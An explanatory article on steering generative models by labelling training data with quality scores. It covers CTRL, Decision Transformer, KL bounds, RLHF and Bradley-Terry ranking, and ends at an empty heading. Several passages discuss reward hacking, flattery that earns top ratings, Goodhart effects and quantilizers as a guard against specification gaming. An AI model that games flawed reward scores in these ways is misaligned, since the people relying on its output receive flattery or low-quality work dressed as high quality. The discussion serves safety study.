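# Steering generative models by labelling training data with quality scores

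## What a quality label is and where the idea came from

A quality label is a short marker, attached to an example in a generative model's training data, that indicates how good the example is. It may be a word such as "high", a score such as "score_9", or a special token created for the purpose. A generative model is a program that learns from a collection of texts, pictures or other data to produce new items of the same kind. If its developers label the collection and then train the model in the usual way, it learns what sort of output goes with each label, and a user who wants good output begins the request with the highest label. This is called conditional training because the model learns the distribution of examples given a label. Quality labels are a type of control code. Control codes are pieces of text, tokens or input vectors that describe a training example, for instance by its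 author or language, and that a user supplies later to get output matching that description.

### How generative models learn

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In training, the model processes a passage from the corpus and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the actual next token. The probability of a text x of n tokens is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), and training minimises the negative logarithm of this product over the corpus. To generate text, a program repeatedly draws a token from the model's probabilities given the text so far and appends it.

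Diffusion models, which many image generators use, start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) describes a simple form of the method called flow matching. During training, a picture x is mixed with random noise ε of the same size: x_t = (1 − t)ε + tx, where t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean picture). A neural network receives the mixture and the value of t, and learns to predict x − ε, the direction from the noise to the picture. Many pictures could produce the same mixture, so the best prediction is an average of the directions that fit it. Generation begins with fresh noise and takes a series of small steps, each in the direction the network predicts. In *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026), the network also receives a numerical encoding of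 the user's prompt, so a quality label written into the prompt reaches the network through that encoding.

Both procedures train a model only to imitate its data. A language or image model that learned its data perfectly would produce good and bad items in the same proportions as the data. If one poem in ten in the corpus is excellent, about one in ten of the model's poems will be excellent. Such a model's output is average in the sense that its mean quality matches that of the data, though individual poems vary as much as the originals did. Making the model larger doesn't raise this mean, because a better imitator also imitates the bad poems better.

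The best-known remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017. Its first stage collects pairwise comparisons: people look at two outputs for the same prompt and say which is better. Its second stage fits a reward model, a network that gives each output a score. The link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons, in the form that *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives:

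P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred. An answer that leads by one point has a 73 per cent chance, and one that leads by two points has an 88 per cent chance. In the last stage, an optimisation algorithm changes the language model itself. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the effect as raising the probability of preferred answers and lowering that of the others.

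That last stage usually includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model. According to *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025), the penalty is intended to preserve the model's command of language and to prevent reward hacking, in which output gets a high score from the reward model without having the quality the score was meant to measure.

Conditional training can start from the same comparisons and reward model as RLHF. It differs in the last stage, which adds the score to the model's input and uses ordinary generative training.

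### Five stars and one star

Suppose an archive holds ten thousand poems, and its readers gave a thousand of them five stars and the others one star. A developer writes the rating in front of each poem:

```
5 stars: The ice went out on Tuesday, and the geese ...
1 star: My love is like a lovely thing I love ...
```

The developer then trains a language model on the file by next-token prediction, as before. In the formula, every p(x) becomes p(x | c), where c is the label. The text after "5 stars:" in the file is always a poem that readers liked, so the model can improve its predictions by learning what distinguishes those poems. After training, the user types "5 stars:" and the model continues from there. An ideal imitator of this archive would then write a five-star poem every time, rather than the one time in ten it would without labels.

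The nine thousand weak poems stay in the training data. Filtering would discard everything below a threshold and leave only a tenth of the archive to train on. Bad poems still contain English, line breaks and rhymes, and a small model needs all the examples of those it can get. Under conditional training, the model learns from the weak poems without taking them as the standard, provided that it can tell the good poems from the weak ones. But a model can ignore a label that doesn't help it predict the text, and it's far from obvious that a poem's quality is as easy to detect from its text as whether it's in German.

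### Authors, genres and addresses

The practice of writing a description into the text began with traits that leave a clear trace. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer and researcher, tried it in 2015 and describes the experiment in *RNN Metadata for Mimicking Author Style*. He used a char-RNN, a small recurrent network that predicts text one character at a time. If such a network is trained on Shakespeare and the Bible combined, it produces something halfway between them, because nothing in the file marks which is which. To fix this, Branwen put the author's name and a vertical bar at the start of each long line, as in "SHAKESPEARE|", and started generation with the same string. An early run with seven authors was unimpressive. One request for Shakespeare returned a chapter heading and some dialogue that reads like a Victorian novel. With about thirty books, one per author, the network often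 produced text visibly similar to the requested author's writing.

Other researchers had already supplied such information separately from the text, feeding it into the network at every step. Lipton and colleagues did this in 2015 for beer reviews, with the type of beer as the extra input. They worried that a label given only at the start would fade from a recurrent network's memory over hundreds of characters. Branwen preferred to put the label in the text itself because that requires changing only the text file, not the network. Most quality labels for language models have the same advantage.

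Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) brought the inline form to a large model in *CTRL*. The model, from Salesforce Research, had 1.63 billion parameters, which was large for its time, and was trained on 140 gigabytes of text. They split the text into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens and put a code for the source at the front of each: "Wikipedia", "Books", "Reviews", or a name for one of 45 Reddit forums, such as "Horror" or "Legal". The codes came from information already attached to the text, so nobody had to annotate it. For web pages the code was the page's address, and CTRL learned to use details in it such as the date. Given an invented news address about a US president meeting a British prime minister, CTRL wrote about Bush and Blair when the address contained the year 2007, Obama and Cameron for 2014, and Trump and May for 2018.

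CTRL also labelled Amazon reviews with their star ratings, using the code "Rating:" followed by a number. Given "Rating: 5.0", the model wrote a delighted review of a hair product, and given "Rating: 1.0", it wrote a complaint about a flimsy case. These ratings measure the reviewer's opinion of the product rather than the quality of the review, and a one-star review can be very well written. CTRL therefore showed that a model could follow a score in its input, but left open whether it could follow a score for the quality of the text itself.

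After CTRL appeared, Branwen asked whether a model trained on rated text would produce its best work if the prompt began with "5 stars". At first he thought it probably wouldn't. He thought goodness was too subtle a property compared with author or genre, even with many megabytes of ratings to learn from.

### Rewards as commands

Meanwhile, researchers in reinforcement learning had reached the same idea in a different way. Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, that acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards. The sum of the rewards over a period of time is called the return. Conventional methods often learn to predict the return from each action and then pick actions with high predicted returns. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019), drafts of which date back to December 2017, instead makes the reward an input. The agent receives a command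 of the form "get so much reward within so much time" and responds with an action.

The training examples come from hindsight. Between any two moments of a past run, the agent collected some total reward, so its action at the first moment counts as a correct response to the command to collect exactly that total in that time. By Schmidhuber's count, a single run of 1,000 steps yields roughly half a million such examples. Failures are as usable as successes, since a run that earned nothing shows how to earn nothing. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) rests on the same observation that a poor run is optimal supervision for a model told to get a poor return.

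Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the principle with an environment so small that the whole of the agent's knowledge fits in four rows:

| State | Desired return | Steps allowed | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | 2 | 1 | a₁ |
| s₀ | 1 | 1 | a₂ |
| s₀ | 1 | 2 | a₁ |
| s₁ | −1 | 1 | a₃ |

From s₀, action a₁ gives a reward of 2 and leads to s₁, where the next step gives a reward of −1. It is therefore the right action for both the command "2 in one step" and the command "1 in two steps". In general, the table entry is the conditional probability of an action given the state, the return and the time, and one can estimate it by counting past runs. A realistic environment has far too many states to count, so a neural network learns to approximate these probabilities, including for commands that no past run matches.

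Barto and Dietterich wrote in 2004 that there is in general no way to turn a reinforcement learning problem into a supervised one. Srivastava and colleagues quote this view and don't claim to have refuted it. They concede that their method does not formally maximise expected return, though it did well in practice on some tasks. To push the agent towards high returns, they trained it only on the best runs so far, which meant that it might no longer follow commands to achieve low returns.

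### The Decision Transformer format

In *Decision Transformer* (2021), Chen, Lu and colleagues put the idea into the form that language models use. They trained a model with the architecture of GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, on recorded episodes of games and simulated robots. An episode might, for example, have three steps with rewards 0, 2 and 1.

1. For each step, add up the rewards from that step to the end. Chen and colleagues call the sum the return-to-go. Here the three values are 3, 3 and 1.
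2. Write the episode as one sequence in which each step contributes its return-to-go, then the state, then the action: 3, s₁, a₁, 3, s₂, a₂, 1, s₃, a₃. The return comes before the action, so the model sees it when it has to choose.
3. Turn each entry into a vector, with a separate learned layer for returns, states and actions, and add a vector that encodes the time step. The model sees only the last K steps, which makes 3K entries. K was 30 for most of the Atari games in the tests and 50 for Pong.
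4. Train the model to predict each action from everything up to and including the state before it. Predicting the returns and states as well brought no improvement.
5. To use the model, supply a target return, say 3, and the starting state. The model produces an action, and the environment answers with a reward and a new state.
6. Subtract the reward from the target, append the new target and the new state, and ask for the next action. After rewards of 0 and 2 the target stands at 1.

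Chen and colleagues give a toy example in which the training data are random walks, with no expert play. The task is to find the shortest path to a goal in a small network of nodes, with a reward of −1 for every step spent away from the goal. A model trained on these walks still produces shortest paths when it is given the highest possible return at each node as its target.

They also tested whether the target return did anything that filtering wouldn't do, by training models without return targets on the best 10, 25 or 40 per cent of the data, and on all of it. On the simulated robots, where data were plentiful, copying the best tenth did as well as Decision Transformer, with average scores of 56.7 and 56.1. On Atari they used only 500,000 recorded steps, 1 per cent of the available data, and filtering did badly. In Breakout, on a scale where a professional player scores 100, copying the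 best tenth scored 28.5, copying everything 138.9, and Decision Transformer 267.5. These results fit the idea that models learn something from weak examples, but the evidence is thin. Each figure averages only three training runs, the Breakout scores varied widely between runs, and on two of the four games no version came close to a professional's score.

These results are five years old and come from small models. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) now gives the method a chapter and identifies its central limitation as the difficulty of trajectory stitching, which means joining the good opening of one recorded episode to the good ending of another. Research on conditioning agents has also turned to other inputs. In *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026) train an agent under many variations of the reward function, with the rewards computed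 afterwards from the same experience, and find that it gets better at the original task.

A labelled poem is simpler than a labelled episode because its single score stays fixed at the front, whereas an episode's return-to-go falls as rewards come in. Chen and colleagues name this as the difference between their method and controlled text generation. Without the environment and the subtraction of rewards, Decision Transformer reduces to "5 stars:" followed by a poem. Branwen later proposed the method he had doubted, with the refinement of training on lists of samples sorted by quality. *RNN Metadata for Mimicking Author Style* now includes reinforcement learning as the most extreme use of inline labels, where one writes the reward into the text and then generates from a high-reward code. By 2022 a fine-tuning method called Quark was doing this with language models.

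## Why asking for a high score changes the output

Let x be one possible output, such as a poem, and let p(x) be its probability in the training data. Some outputs are likelier than others to earn the top label, and p(label | x) is the chance that x earns it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, gives the distribution from which a perfectly trained model draws when a user asks for that label:

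p(x | label) = p(x) · p(label | x) / p(label)

Asking for a label multiplies the probability of each output x by p(label | x) / p(label), where p(label) is the share of all the data that carries the label. Outputs that receive the label more often than average become more common, and the others become rarer. In the archive of ten thousand poems, asking for five stars multiplies the probability of a five-star poem by 1/0.1 = 10 and that of a one-star poem by 0. An output with probability zero in the data stays at zero.

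Ratings are usually noisier than in that archive, because readers disagree and the same poem might get five stars from one of them and two from another. Suppose there are only four possible outputs:

| Output | p(x) | p(label \| x) | Product | p(x \| label) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.39 |

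The products add up to p(label) = 0.18, and dividing each product by 0.18 gives the last column. D goes from the rarest output to the most common. A still turns up about one time in nine, because raters occasionally gave it the top label. If the same raters judged new outputs generated by asking for the top label, they would give that label to about 39 per cent of them. That is more than double the original 18 per cent, but it is far below 100 per cent because some outputs in the data got the top label by chance.

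### How far the label can move the output

The usual measure of how far one distribution q lies from another distribution p is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) log(q(x) / p(x))

It is zero when the two are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Putting p(x | label) in place of q and applying Bayes' rule splits the divergence into two parts:

D = Σ p(x | label) log p(label | x) + log(1 / p(label))

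The first part is an average of logarithms of probabilities, so it can't be above zero, and the divergence is at most log(1/p(label)). In the example, the divergence is about 0.46 nats and the bound is log(1/0.18) = 1.71 nats. The divergence equals the bound only if every output either always or never gets the label, as in the archive of poems, where both are log 10 = 2.30 nats.

A similar limit holds for each output separately. Since p(label | x) is at most 1, no output can become more than 1/p(label) times as likely as before. In the example, that limit is 5.6, and D's probability rises the most, by a factor of 3.9.

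Asking for the top label limits how much more common a rare, terrible output can become. Suppose one output in a million contains something terrible that the raters failed to notice, and a tenth of the data has the top label. Asking for that label raises the rate to at most ten in a million. A program that searches for the single highest-scoring output has no such limit, and might choose the terrible one every time.

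The limit does much less against faults that are already fairly common. If one answer in 200 is flattery that always gets the top label, the same request raises flattery to one answer in 20. A small divergence doesn't guarantee variety either. A distribution that drops half of the original outputs (by probability) and keeps the rest in proportion has a divergence of only log 2, or 0.69 nats. *ARMOR* (2026) notes that the penalty in reinforcement learning, which uses the divergence in the same direction, discourages a model from producing text that is unlikely under the original model, but not from abandoning valid kinds of text. If raters dislike sonnets, a request for the top label may remove nearly all the sonnets while adding little to the divergence.

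The bound also does not guarantee that the output gets better. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the measured score as the sum of true quality and an independent error, and study how the average true quality of outputs that score above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If very large errors are rare enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a large one shrinks more slowly than any exponential, and quality has a much lighter tail, average quality falls back to that of the unselected outputs, because nearly every extreme score is then due to an extreme error. Kwa et al. examined two reward models and found that their scores mostly looked light-tailed, which is reassuring. But they also doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice, so a more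 exclusive label does not necessarily mean better output.

### The same target by filtering

Filtering the training data for the top label has the same target distribution. Out of a hundred examples in the proportions of the table, the filter keeps two As, three Bs, six Cs and seven Ds. An ideal imitator of those eighteen examples produces the four outputs with probabilities 0.11, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.39. Rejection sampling also targets this distribution. It involves training on everything without labels, generating outputs, having them rated and discarding those that miss the top label. Here it would take 5.6 attempts on average for each output kept, whereas conditional training does the work of selection once, during training.

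Filtering and conditional training differ in how they use the data. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compares them on the same number of training tokens. The filter discards documents whose average score falls below a threshold and repeats the rest to reach that number. Conditional training uses all the documents, with a label in front of each sentence or line. The two methods therefore aim at slightly different text in these experiments, since a good document can contain a bad sentence. As with the weak poems, the network still learns something from the text marked as bad, because it uses the same parameters for all labels.

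Conditional training also preserves a model of the whole collection, which a model trained on filtered data cannot recover. In the example, the outputs without the top label have the distribution 0.46, 0.33, 0.17 and 0.04. Mixing 82 per cent of that with 18 per cent of the top-label distribution restores the original 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues (2026) state in *MIRO* that their image generator, trained on every level of several scores, reproduces the full variety of the data when averaged over the levels in their original proportions.

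One clear advantage of filtering is that it works even if the network would have ignored a label. The weak examples are absent from the training data, so the network can't confuse them with the good ones.

### The target of RLHF

Reinforcement learning instead looks for the distribution with the highest expected reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this distribution is a poor generative model. If a single text has the highest reward, the best policy is to produce that text every time. This would be true even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because the objective does not reward variety. A developer who wants varied outputs has to include variety in the objective.

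The KL penalty does this. The model π now has to maximise the expected reward minus β · D(π ‖ p), where p is the starting model and β sets the price of moving away from it. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the optimum. Differentiate the objective with respect to the probability π(x) of each output, with a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to 1, and set the result to zero:

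r(x) − β (log(π(x) / p(x)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(x) gives

π(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting model in the place of p(x) and exp(r(x)/β) in the place of p(label | x). Korbak and colleagues conclude that RLHF with a KL penalty is really an approximate way to update the starting model on evidence about what people prefer. Suppose that the reward is r(x) = log p(label | x), that β is 1 and that the starting model has learned the data perfectly. The optimum is then exactly the distribution that conditional training aims at.

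With other values of β, the targets separate. Setting β to 1/2 squares p(label | x), which amounts to asking for outputs that two independent raters would both give the top label. Setting it to 1/4 demands agreement among four. For the four outputs, the results are:

| Target | A | B | C | D | Divergence from the data (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
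| Top label, or β = 1 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| β = 1/2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 1.26 |
| β = 1/4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 2.01 |
| β → 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.30 |

As β falls, the optimum concentrates on the highest reward. At β = 1/4, it has already shifted by more than 1.71 nats, the most that asking for the top label can shift the output. Conditional training has no β, and its strength depends on which labels the data contain, unless the user adds guidance. Guidance exaggerates the label's effect, so it also removes the 1.71-nat limit.

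Training without reinforcement learning can also target the same distribution as RLHF. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* includes one such method, reward-weighted regression, which multiplies the loss on each piece of text by exp(r/β). If each output is a single piece, an ideal network trained this way learns the distribution p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

The optimum concentrates on one output only if that output alone has the highest reward. Many recent systems use a pass/fail reward, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, so all the passing outputs tie. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves that in this case the optimum approaches the starting model conditioned on a pass as β falls towards zero. This is the closest distribution to the starting model among those that never fail. The two methods therefore have the same ideal target again.

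Conditioning and reinforcement learning can still produce different models, because a real network can't match the target exactly and the two methods penalise errors differently. In Dymetman's example, three of five possible outputs pass, and conditioning on a pass gives those three probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. One imperfect model keeps the three in proportion but produces a failing output 7 per cent of the time. Another fails only 2 per cent of the time but puts 88 per cent of its probability on a single passing output. When β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model, is below about 0.06, the second model scores higher on the reinforcement learning objective, even though it has lost most of the variety.

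Conditional training uses next-token training, which minimizes the divergence in the other direction, D(target ‖ model). This divergence is large when the model gives very little probability to outputs that are likely under the target. By this measure the first model is much better, at 0.07 nats from the target against 0.91 for the second. Conditional training should therefore err by letting some weak outputs through, and reinforcement learning with a small β by producing repetitive ones.

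The formula for the optimum also describes only where training would end if it ran to completion. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping early at a chosen divergence. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why the expected reward rises roughly with the square root of the divergence during RLHF.

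### Quantilizers

Asking for the top label is similar to quantilization, which AI safety researchers had already studied. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper as an alternative to agents that always choose the action with the highest expected score. Such agents are prone to reward hacking. A quantilizer takes a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, sorts them by score and chooses one at random from the top fraction q.

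If a developer gives the top label to the best-scoring tenth of a collection, an ideal model asked for that label is a quantilizer with q = 0.1. Every output in the top tenth becomes ten times as likely, and the model never produces the others. Taylor's main guarantee follows from the fact that no output becomes more than ten times as likely. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, the expected harm from relying on such a quantilizer is at most ten times that from relying on the base distribution. Taylor also showed that the quantilizer has the highest expected score among all distributions that make no output more than 1/q times as likely.

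Requesting a high score works less well than a quantilizer when the labels are noisy. In the example, a quantilizer with q = 0.18 that knew each output's true chance of earning the top label would choose D 56 per cent of the time and C the rest. Raters would then give the top label to 52 per cent of its outputs. Because of noise in the ratings, requesting the top label achieves only 39 per cent under the same limit of 5.6.

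*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives conditions for the guarantee. The paper splits an action's true value into the score and a remainder that the score misses. Quantilizing gives the best worst-case result if the remainder can be very bad but there is a limit to how good it can be, and the base distribution is reasonably good on average. If the remainder can be very good but only moderately bad, either plain imitation or outright maximisation gives a better guarantee. If the remainder has no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee.

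Carey also tried the idea on three simulated tasks with flawed scores: a car between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball game. The quantilizers were networks that imitated only the best-scoring human demonstrations, so this was a test of filtering. In all three tasks they did better by the true measure than reinforcement learning agents that maximised the flawed score. For the hopping robot, imitating the top 1 per cent of demonstrations also worked much better than imitating all of them. But the quantilizers did somewhat worse than full imitation on the car task and on pinball, the only task with a theoretical guarantee.

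Repetition weakens the protection further, and MIRI reports that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If each output does harm separately, a thousand requests for the top tenth still do at most ten times as much harm as a thousand ordinary requests. But some harms require a particular combination of outputs. If five outputs are needed and each becomes up to ten times more likely, the combination can become 100,000 times more likely.

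### What a trained network learns instead

Everything so far concerns an exact conditional distribution. A trained network has seen only a sample from it and has a limited number of parameters, and Carey warns that a guarantee for the exact distribution needn't carry over to a network that approximates it. The training loss shows where the approximation will be worst. Averaged over labelled data, and leaving out a constant that no network can reduce, the loss on the text is

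Σ p(c) · D(p(x | c) ‖ π(x | c))

where the sum runs over the labels c and π is the network. Each label's error counts in proportion to the label's share of the data. If one label covers half the examples and another covers 1 per cent, the same error costs fifty times as much on the common label as on the rare one. Training will therefore spend most of its effort on the common label, although the rare one may be the only label that users ever ask for.

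Training gives a network only a small incentive to use the labels. In the four-output example, a network that had learned the unlabelled distribution perfectly but ignored the labels would have a loss only 0.11 nats per output higher than that of a perfect conditional model. If each output were a 500-token text with a loss of 2 nats per token, the total loss would be about 1,000 nats, and using the label would reduce it by about one part in ten thousand. By the earlier bound, label c can contribute no more than p(c) log(1/p(c)) to this reduction, which is 0.35 nats for a label on half the data and less than 0.05 for a label on 1 per cent. Networks can learn from such a small signal, as CTRL did with the star ratings of reviews, but they need many examples.

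Rare labels also have few training examples. One per cent of the ten thousand poems is a hundred poems, and a network that trains on them repeatedly may memorise them instead of learning what they have in common. The poems just below them in quality help, because the network can transfer part of what it learns from one label to the next. Still, developers face a trade-off, because a more exclusive label describes better output but is harder for the network to learn. Dufour and colleagues sort each score into bins that hold a balanced share of the images, so that no level has too few images to learn from.

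A label that is common across the training data can be rare for a particular kind of question. The relevant share is p(label | prompt), the fraction of answers to that kind of question that earned the top label. It may be a tenth for recipes and close to zero for questions about Portuguese tax law. If it is exactly zero, Bayes' rule does not define a distribution over answers. The network will still generate an answer by extrapolating from the top-rated answers to other questions, but neither of the bounds applies to the result.

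## Turning ratings and rankings into scores

A model trained on quality labels can separate good examples from bad only as accurately as the scores behind those labels do. The scores come from people, from models used in place of people, or from records of what people chose to read, watch or download.

### Where scores come from

Star ratings are the simplest source of scores, because each number applies directly to one item and many collections already include them. But raters use the scale differently, so one reader's three stars may mean the same as another's five. Ratings also bunch together when all the items are fairly good, so most of a well-chosen collection may end up with four stars.

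Pairwise comparisons don't need a rating scale, and a rater can often choose between two poems that would both get four stars. But a single comparison carries at most one bit of information, so producing usable scores requires several comparisons per item and a statistical model fitted to the results.

Ratings and rankings are both expensive to collect. In *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, Branwen estimates that a million ratings, at two a minute, would take more than 8,333 hours and cost about $83,000 at $10 an hour. He gathered about 7,400 for a project on folk tunes and found even an hour of rating exhausting.

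Developers can instead have people rate a small sample and train a reward model to score the rest. Branwen's reward model often failed to detect tunes that repeated the same few notes over and over. He suspected he had too few ratings, since OpenAI had needed up to 60,000 for some language tasks. Many of those tunes came from a reinforcement learning run optimising for high scores, so such tunes should be rarer when a reward model only scores existing items.

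A language model can score documents without human ratings. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave an open-weight model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a rubric with five criteria: writing style, expertise, educational value, factual density and accuracy, and efficiency. The model reasons about a document, explains its assessment, and gives a score from 1 to 5 on each criterion and overall. A developer can read the explanations and revise the rubric. Cui and colleagues warn that the scores may not be comparable across domains. They also suspect that their rubric, written for general text, rewarded conventional boilerplate in computer code.

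Popularity counts, such as votes or downloads, are free and can cover millions of items, but they measure exposure as well as quality. Branwen suggests using them as rough comparisons, in which the more popular of two tunes wins and a real tune beats a machine-made one. A reward model could learn from these comparisons first and then from human ratings.

### From comparisons to one score per item

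The Bradley-Terry model turns comparisons into scores. According to Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formulated it again in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength s, and the probability that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

This is the formula from RLHF in another notation, with the score as the logarithm of the strength. The odds that A beats B are s_A to s_B, so odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1, and if B beats C twice out of three, they are 2 to 1. The odds that A beats C are then 6 to 1, so A should win about 86 per cent of the time, even if nobody has compared the two.

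Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. A's score is log 3 = 1.10 above B's, and B's is log 2 = 0.69 above C's. Only the differences affect the predictions, so the developer can choose the zero point. Setting C's score to 0 gives A 1.79 and B 0.69. Setting the average to 0 gives A 0.96, B −0.14 and C −0.83.

Real comparisons are rarely this consistent. Suppose raters compare each pair 12 times. A beats B 9 times and B beats C 8 times, as before, but A beats C only 9 times instead of the 10.3 that those two results imply. No three scores reproduce all these results, so a program looks for the scores that make them most likely. It starts with arbitrary scores and uses them to predict how many comparisons each item should win. It then raises the score of any item that won more often than predicted and lowers the score of any that won less often, repeating this until the predicted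 totals match the real ones. A has 18 wins, B 11 and C 7, and the final scores are 1.36, 0.49 and 0. These scores imply that A beats B 70 per cent of the time, B beats C 62 per cent and A beats C 80 per cent.

The model assumes that a single scale explains every result. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, all by the same margin, the three get equal scores, which don't show who usually beats whom. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which the preferences of language-model judges violated this assumption.

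### Why comparisons must overlap

If raters compare poems only with poems and songs only with songs, the data can't show whether the best poem is better than the best song, because adding 100 to every poem's score changes none of the predictions. Branwen's rating script used each tune in only one comparison, which suits a reward model but leaves Bradley-Terry with thousands of unconnected pairs. To get a common scale, he recommends enough overlap between comparisons to form a ranking.

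Connecting all the items through comparisons doesn't guarantee finite scores. If a poem has won every comparison, each increase in its score makes those results slightly more likely, so its best-fitting score is infinite. In 1957, Lester Ford gave the exact condition for the scores to be finite and unique. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) describes this condition using arrows drawn from each item to every item it has beaten at least once. The condition holds if you can get from any item to any other by following the arrows.

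Large collections will often fail this test, because an item with an even chance in each of seven comparisons has a 1 in 128 chance of winning all seven. The usual remedy is a prior, an assumption that scores tend to lie near the average unless the results show otherwise. The prior keeps every score finite and gives items with no comparisons a starting value.

The precision of a score depends on how many comparisons the item has and how predictable they were. If one side has a probability p of winning under the model, the comparison contributes p(1 − p) units of information about the difference in scores, which is 0.25 for an even match, 0.09 at 90 per cent and 0.01 at 99 per cent. Seven even matches contribute 1.75 units, so the standard error is about 1/√1.75 = 0.76, even if the opponents' scores are known exactly. An item with a half chance of winning each match could therefore easily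 get the score of one that wins two-thirds. Halving the error takes 28 even matches in total.

Han and colleagues treat the comparisons as an electrical network, where each comparison is a wire between two items. The error in the difference between two scores grows with the electrical resistance between the items, so it is large if a single long chain of comparisons connects them and small if many short chains do. For randomly chosen pairs, Han and colleagues prove that all the scores become accurate together if the number of opponents per item grows faster than the square of the logarithm of the number of items. A fixed seven comparisons per item does not meet this condition, although it may be enough to sort a collection into a few broad bins.

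### Choosing the next pair

A comparison between two evenly matched items gives about 25 times as much information as one whose result is 99 per cent certain. A sensible procedure is to compare random pairs first, fit the scores, and then compare items with similar scores, starting with those whose scores are least certain.

If only the very best items matter, Branwen proposes comparing the item with the highest estimated score against a strong challenger. To choose the challenger, the program draws a plausible score at random for each of the other items, given how uncertain that item's score is, and picks the item with the highest draw. A person compares the two, and the program refits the model. This method quickly stops asking people to compare items that are unlikely to be among the best.

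Quality labels require something in between, because a developer only needs to know which side of a boundary an item falls on. Comparisons are most useful near the boundary of the top label. Putting close neighbours in exact order would take far too many comparisons. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that it takes 617 comparisons without ties to reliably detect that one competitor beats another 55 per cent of the time, but only 37 if it wins 70 per cent.

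### Ranks, drift and anchors

Raters often sort a short list of outputs from best to worst. An output's position is an unreliable quality score because first place in a list of 200 means much more than first place in a list of 2. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 200 random outputs is on average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 2 is only 0.6 above. In a quarter of random pairs, both outputs are below the median, so the winner is too. When the lists overlap, Branwen recommends fitting Bradley-Terry scores, so that first-place outputs of very different quality don't get the same score.

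Bradley-Terry scores are still relative to the collection, so they shift as it changes. Suppose a thousand outputs have scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The generative model then improves, and its next thousand outputs score 2 points higher on average, with the same spread. If the program rescales all two thousand scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an old output that scored 1 now scores 0, although its text hasn't changed. Labels from before and after the rescaling are therefore inconsistent, and a developer who mixes them trains the model on two meanings for each label.

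One solution is to relabel everything after each fit. Another is to include anchors, which are items with fixed scores, in every round. Branwen suggests using random outputs as a permanent zero point, but any competent output beats random noise, so these comparisons provide almost no information about how good the output is.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured this effect when ranking 22 language models. They ranked the models by comparing their answers with those of a single anchor model, then compared that ranking with one based on every possible pair. On a scale where 1 means identical order, the ranking scored 0.96 with a mid-level anchor, Gemma 3 27B, but 0.82 with o3, the strongest model in the set. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those comparisons did not help rank the others. The experiment ranked models, but the same reasoning applies to documents. It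 favours using several anchors at different levels and comparing each new output mainly with those near its own level.

### A test of pairwise labels

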